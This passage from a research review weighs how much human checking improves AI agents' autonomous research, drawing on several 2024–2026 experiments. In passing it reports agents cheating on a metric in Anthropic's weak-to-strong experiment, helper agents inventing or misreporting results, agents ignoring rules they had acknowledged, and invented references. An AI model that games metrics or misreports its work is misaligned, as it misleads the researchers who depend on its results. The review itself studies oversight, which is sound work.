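Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which usually abandoned attractive claims that failed a test. Seven of the 11 colleagues had expected the agents to select favourable findings. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, the agents repeatedly found ways to cheat. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents in the Kirgis study had no single number to maximise.

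### Would a brief human check have helped?

Kirgis and colleagues did not run a version with human checkpoints, so the answer has to be inferred from the logs and reviews.

If one of the original authors had spent half an hour with each agent at the end of the first day, she would have seen that the Personas agent had stopped exploring far too early, and she could have sent it back to explore further. She would probably also have objected to the hand-picked traits, as the reviewer later did. In the TabPFN run, she would have arrived a few hours after the agent discarded its sixth approach, with four days left.

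Her knowledge of the field could also have saved time, since a few minutes of conversation could have given the agent two facts that Nguyen raised in his review. He wrote that he already knew from experience that the agent's signals didn't work, and that plenty of datasets have real changes over time or between groups, while the agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

The page-limit violation and the unspent budget would have been even easier to catch. A short program can count pages and restart an agent that stops too soon, so neither check needs a person. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent early stopping with written rules about exploration, but the agents acknowledged the rules and later ignored them. Checking during the run might therefore work better than adding instructions at the start.

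The lack of creative solutions would have been much harder to fix. The agents had already responded to accurate criticism from the AI reviewers with caveats, and they might have treated a person's criticism the same way. She could have told them which objection mattered most, which the AI reviews did not make clear. But if she also had to design the better experiment, she would be doing the hardest part of the research herself, and half an hour might not be enough.

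The interventions that did happen came too late to show much. Reviewers still found the papers very hard to read after people asked for clearer writing. The Personas agent spent five days on a narrow version of the question, then used its extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

On these two questions, stopping for a daily review would have sacrificed little progress, because the agents made so little in the days they worked alone. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively think that more reasoning by the model might improve the results, but that more time would mostly have produced longer papers with the same faults.

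### How far can two papers take us?

Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents would succeed. The surveyed colleagues had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak accept. If that were the true success rate for each question, both agents would still fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same research questions in their own way. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, commented in passing that it missed the point of his team's paper, a comparison a blind reviewer would not have made. Still, his main criticisms were about the choice of data and measures, and the agent's own AI reviewer had raised similar ones.

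Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. For example, the agents had to submit a paper rather than simply report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

The scaffold may also have held the agents back. A bug in it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, although the run with more restarts received the lower grade. They also point out that a similar set-up with an older Claude model had built and released an iPhone app on its own, which suggests that the scaffold was good enough for a long engineering project.

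To test this further, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. The new agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different ideas, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, which the Opus agent had used only in a final check. But its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and they judged that it made no new contribution. The repeat covered only one of the two questions, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol in general, but it makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw caused the failures.

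Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in the natural sciences, and the title of their paper, *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, is also their conclusion. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised research agents wrote full papers, and experts compared each one with a published original. The experts had not written the originals, so they had less reason to favour a particular approach. But the originals were already public, so an agent might have seen the answer in its training data or found it online.

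All these results may already be out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's benchmark scores are much higher, but they may not carry over to open-ended research. ARC Prize, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, cautioned that its test environments are bounded and predictable, not open-ended, according to R&D World. Kirgis and colleagues plan to study more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They need special access for Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in advanced AI research. As of December 2026, they did not appear to have published results from these follow-ups.

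## How much does human input during a research project improve the result?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but made poor research decisions, which a person checking in once a day might have corrected. A few experiments have directly varied the amount of human input, and in most of them AI systems produced better research with some input than with none. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the comparisons are small, and in the most detailed one a script provided the input instead of a human.

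### Supervising without reading the work

The experiment with the most participants took place in 2024, before agents could do much research alone. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly sorted 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper to check. They also randomly assigned each team a way of working. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the analysis code themselves.

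Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the paper's numbers from the original data and code, find errors in the code or data, and run two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a finding depends on a particular choice of method. The organisers had chosen papers they already knew contained errors. The teams with AI used GPT-4 and, at later events, GPT-4o.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
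|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time, if successful | 79 minutes | 92 minutes | 175 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

The AI-led teams, which did worst on every measure, still had people exchanging messages with ChatGPT and giving it the files it needed. Unlike members of the AI-assisted teams, these people couldn't look at the work or do any of it themselves. The 54-point gap in reproduction is therefore better evidence about supervisors who can't inspect the material than about autonomous runs. A busy person who approves each step of a project without examining it is in much the same position.

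ChatGPT didn't help the teams that could read everything, either. They reproduced the numbers about as often as the human-only teams, were no faster, and found fewer than half as many major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that some relied on ChatGPT too much. AI-assisted teams that used it less found more errors, but they were also less likely to reproduce the numbers, and each team chose how much to use it. The difference in major errors found appeared only among teams using the statistics program Stata, not R, so it may not be general.

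Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) conclude in the published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, that this kind of checking still needs expert judgement. They add that an AI reproducing 37% of results could be useful where human review would cost too much.

### Seven amounts of input

Later systems can carry out a project alone, so researchers can compare the same system with and without human help. Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in 2025, had an autonomous mode and a co-pilot mode, and users could decide how often to give feedback. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Laboratory's developers found that human participation at each stage improved the quality of the work.

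Liu and colleagues compared seven amounts of human input. Their system, AutoResearchClaw, divides a project into 23 stages, from choosing a research angle to verifying the references. Several AI agents debate the hypotheses and later the results. If an experiment crashes, the system tries to repair it. A program also checks that the numbers in the paper match the experimental records.

The system attempted ten small machine learning topics once in each mode. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, and Liu and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as an acceptance. Some runs produced no valid paper, mostly because the experiments gave no usable results and the system would not write a paper without them.

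| Mode | Stages with outside input | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5.08 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5.03 |
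| CoPilot | All six stages in the Pre- and Post-Experiment modes | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues calculate acceptance only among valid papers, which gives 25% for Full-Auto, 50% for Gate-Only, 87.5% for CoPilot and 50% for Step-by-Step. The table instead counts all ten projects, because those that produce no valid paper are also a loss to the researcher. By that count, CoPilot still has the most accepted papers, but only two more than Step-by-Step.

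One topic, comparing methods of testing a model when there is little data, shows how input could help. In Full-Auto mode, the system wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods had a bias of exactly zero. An automatic check had flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The program that verified the numbers accepted the zeros because they were real outputs of the faulty experiment. In CoPilot mode, the system received instructions to make sure that the methods gave different results and that the slowest one would finish in time. The resulting paper compared nine methods and found differences between them.

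### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Liu and colleagues scripted all of this input in advance, so none of it came from a person watching the run. Scripted advice arrives immediately and takes nobody's time, whereas a real supervisor may be unavailable or misread the results. In the topic with the identical zeros, the advice fits the fault very closely, and whoever wrote it may already have seen the unattended run fail. The seven accepted papers therefore suggest what good advice could achieve, and ordinary supervision would probably achieve less.

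The result for Step-by-Step is puzzling. Liu and colleagues gave each mode the same input at the stages it covered, and Step-by-Step covered every stage. It should therefore have received all the advice that CoPilot did, plus approvals without advice at the other stages. They suggest that these approvals added noise, but it is hard to see why approving a list of search terms would lower a paper's score by two points.

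Chance explains CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step at least as well. Post-Experiment and Full-Auto worked the same way until the experiments had finished, yet one produced six valid papers and the other eight. Most invalid runs failed because they lacked usable results, so that difference is probably luck, and it is as large as CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good, a gap of at least two accepted papers would appear about 65% of the time. CoPilot's lead over Full-Auto, seven accepted papers to two, is more convincing, but a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time if input made no difference.

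It is also unclear how much input CoPilot received. Liu and colleagues list 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their results table, but 19 and 29 in the text. The larger figures may include extra pauses or several comments at one stage. If they are correct, CoPilot received about two thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step, rather than about a quarter.

Liu and colleagues don't say who or what scored the papers in this comparison. In the topic with the identical zeros, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own quality check, one of the stages where CoPilot received advice. A paper could also evidently score well just by being convincing. When Liu and colleagues switched off number verification in a separate test, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced.

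Extra computing can replace some human input. Liu and colleagues also let the system attempt each topic three times without human input and kept the best paper. This raised the average score from 4.03 to 5.62, about half of CoPilot's gain, though only three papers were good enough for acceptance. Three attempts cost between $9 and $45 in model use, probably less than an hour of a researcher's time costs. However, a person or a program still has to choose the best paper, and that choice depends on how accurate the scores are.

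Human input made little difference when only the experiments were graded. Two AI reviewers scored the code, its execution and the analysis of the results on 25 topics, using a detailed list of criteria for each. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. About four fifths of that gap came from the analysis. The score for running the code barely changed, from 0.562 to 0.578.

### Better papers or fewer bad ones?

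For another experiment, this one with real people, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a system that analyses existing survey data and writes a social science paper (*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*). In the supervised version, a person approves the research question, then the strategy for showing that one thing causes another, and finally decides whether the paper is fit to publish. Fixed programs prepare the data and calculate the results. The unsupervised version has no approvals, and the AI writes its own code for both tasks. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

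The supervised and unsupervised versions each ran 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts judged the results without knowing which version had produced them. They found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones.

Part of that difference comes from how Zhu and colleagues counted failures. They counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed paper, because the flaw had gone no further. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 supervised runs lacked a credible strategy for showing causation, yet only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them.

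At most 65 of the supervised runs can have produced a sound paper, compared with 28 of the unsupervised ones, so the supervised runs could still have produced more than twice as many. Refusing to approve a bad paper also helps by keeping it from readers, but the researcher still has no answer to her question.

In one run, the system tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural people with urban people. But a standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers noticed the problem but understated it, and suggested that a smaller sample might fix it. The person in charge judged that the estimate could not show a causal effect and declined to approve the paper.

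The fixed programs account for another part of the difference. In 80 further runs on two of the datasets, Zhu and colleagues varied the programs and the human approvals separately. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 20 runs in each cell.

| | With human approvals | Without human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

The approvals lowered the failure rate by 15 points when the system used fixed programs and by 25 when the AI wrote the code. Replacing AI-written code with fixed programs lowered the rate by 25 points with approvals and by 35 without. The programs therefore seem to have helped more than the human approvals, and they need little attention once written. The approvals removed more failures when the AI wrote its own code, as they would if each safeguard partly made up for the absence of the other. Zhu and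 colleagues think the two may instead reinforce each other. There were too few runs to settle this.

Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent on the three approvals, which could take anywhere from five minutes to most of a day. Their results therefore can't show how many sound papers a researcher would produce per hour of her own time. AutoResearchClaw's results have the same limitation because its human input was scripted.

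### When should people step in?

Both experiments suggest that people add little by helping the AI run its code. In AutoResearchClaw, outside input hardly affected execution. Zhu and colleagues found that data processing or execution was the main fault in only one run of each version. The common faults in the unsupervised runs were invented references or evidence, conclusions that did not match the results, questions that could not be answered from the data, and weak causal arguments.

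It seems better for a person to step in before the experiments, when they can still change the plan, and after them, when they can compare the conclusions with the results. In AutoResearchClaw, input at both times led to seven accepted papers, compared with three when input came at only one of these times. Early advice made plans workable. For one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Late advice kept the claims within what the experiments had shown, but couldn't supply missing results.

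This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the stages where they expected input to matter, and neither experiment compared advice at those stages with the same amount of advice at randomly chosen stages.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for dividing a supervisor's attention. Suppose the AI produces n candidate outputs for one step of a project, such as ten possible analyses. She spends a share λ of her attention on checking that step and the rest on overseeing the whole project. In their model, general oversight improves the quality of everything, while checking the step reduces the trouble of sorting out the candidates. The best share is

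λ = ln(χ·n·a/z) / a,

where a and z measure how effective her attention is at the step and in general, and χ is higher when the candidates are closer to each other in quality. With the invented values a = z = 3 and χ = 1, she should spend 23% of her attention on the step if the AI produces two candidates, and 77% if it produces ten. With only one candidate, she should not check the step at all.

The formula favours more checking for long runs that produce many candidates. But this follows mainly from the assumptions that the trouble grows in proportion to the number of candidates and that only checking the step can reduce it. The experiment didn't measure attention, so it could not test either assumption.

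Another option is to let the system decide when it needs a person. AutoResearchClaw can pause when it estimates that it is uncertain, which would save a great deal of supervision if the estimate were reliable. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it is in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They had five agents repeatedly reproduce results from published code, then asked the agents how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

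A simpler rule is to have the agent ask for help when it gets stuck. In an experiment with people, Nadgir and colleagues instructed the agent to stop after two or three failed attempts to get past the same obstacle. In one session it wasted a lot of time on a wrong approach, then stopped and suggested another, which worked after the person agreed. The rule doesn't help when an agent is wrong without being stuck, as when AutoResearchClaw ran smoothly and produced its eight identical zeros.

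### Do better models need less help?

They probably do for getting published code to run. In the experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They randomised who would attempt each paper by hand and who would use GPT-5.4 in Codex. Each method had 25 attempts, with a limit of three hours.

Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because five manual attempts reached the time limit and no attempts with the agent did. The time with the agent also includes periods when it was working and the person could have done something else, as it did for the students Chen and colleagues studied.

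This experiment compares working with an agent to working without AI, so it doesn't directly measure what the person added to the agent's work. But the researchers recorded when they had to step in. In 19 of the 25 sessions (76%), the agent did all the work once someone had started it. The other six needed human input, ranging from a small suggestion to complete redirection, so about a quarter of the results would have been at risk if nobody had been available.

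In 2024, only 37% of the AI-led teams reproduced their numbers, even with people guiding ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the papers were different and the 2024 teams had to upload files to a chat service, while Codex could search folders and run code itself. Nadgir and colleagues also had no verified answers for their 20 papers, so some of the 19 unaided successes could be wrong.

Some of the improvement may come from better scaffolds. On a benchmark of similar tasks, GPT-5.4 at one setting solved 51% of the tasks in one scaffold and 95% in Codex. At the higher setting that the researchers used in their experiment, it solved 97% in Codex, but it needed help in 24% of the sessions with their 20 papers. The benchmark includes only papers whose code someone has already run successfully, while the code for other papers may not run.

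It could also be that human input matters less whenever a run goes well, whatever the model. In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that human input mainly improves the weakest runs of their system, PaperClaw. Claude scored a paper from an autonomous run at 6.5 out of 10 and a human-steered paper at 7.0. The two had equal scores for soundness and experimental rigour, but the human-steered paper was clearer. A third paper, from an autonomous run that stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0.

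The evidence for this is very thin. The papers were on different topics, so the half-point difference may have nothing to do with the human input, and Ye and colleagues themselves describe the first two scores as a tie at 7.0. They also did not test whether a person could have rescued the stalled run. AutoResearchClaw shows the opposite pattern. CoPilot and Full-Auto produced the same number of valid papers, but human input raised the papers' scores.

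There is less evidence that people have become unnecessary for research judgement. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and still made poor decisions. The unsupervised system that Zhu and colleagues tested had the most trouble with unfamiliar data. It failed in 88% of runs on a population register from Qing-dynasty China, which had only two results in a search of the medical literature, while the supervised version failed in 16%. On UK Biobank, a health dataset with more than 18,000 results, the rates were 64% and 12%.

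The four datasets don't fully fit the pattern, because the smallest improvement came on one that was less common in the literature than UK Biobank. The fixed programs may also explain some of the pattern. If the pattern is real, better models could need less help with well-known material while people remain useful on new material, where much research takes place.

No experiment described here gave the same human input to a weaker and a stronger model, so none can show directly whether the benefit is shrinking as models improve. Zhu and colleagues could test this fairly easily by repeating their 80 runs with two models and recording the time people spend on each approval.

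### When output arrives faster than people can judge it

A supervisor's judgement helps only if she has time to use it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) split twelve Microsoft researchers into three teams and asked them to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. The teams could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot freely. An observer sat with each team and noted what the team did with the AI's output.

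The observers recorded 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted the output once and modified it five times, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Teams may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note them, so the gaps don't prove that nobody evaluated the output. The participants' comments are clearer evidence that checking was limited. One team reported having no time to absorb the AI's results and make informed decisions about them, and two teams admitted that they had continued working instead of checking quality.

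People also worked in separate conversations with the AI, which made their results hard to combine. Claude wrote one team a summary of its hypotheses that was full of unexplained acronyms, and the other members struggled to understand it. About half an hour in, another team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Evidence from AutoResearchClaw suggests that experiment design is one of the stages where human judgement matters most.

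Meanwhile, an autonomous system received the same problem and wrote a complete draft in the time that remained. Nobody scored it or the teams' work, so the sprint can't show which was better. The sprint also had no team without AI, and any group might cut corners with 100 minutes to write a paper. Sankaran and Banerjee point out that the system had not reduced the work of evaluation, only left it to whoever would read the draft.

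When Sankaran and Banerjee asked the teams what they would change, the teams wanted to go through the stages one at a time instead of working in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.
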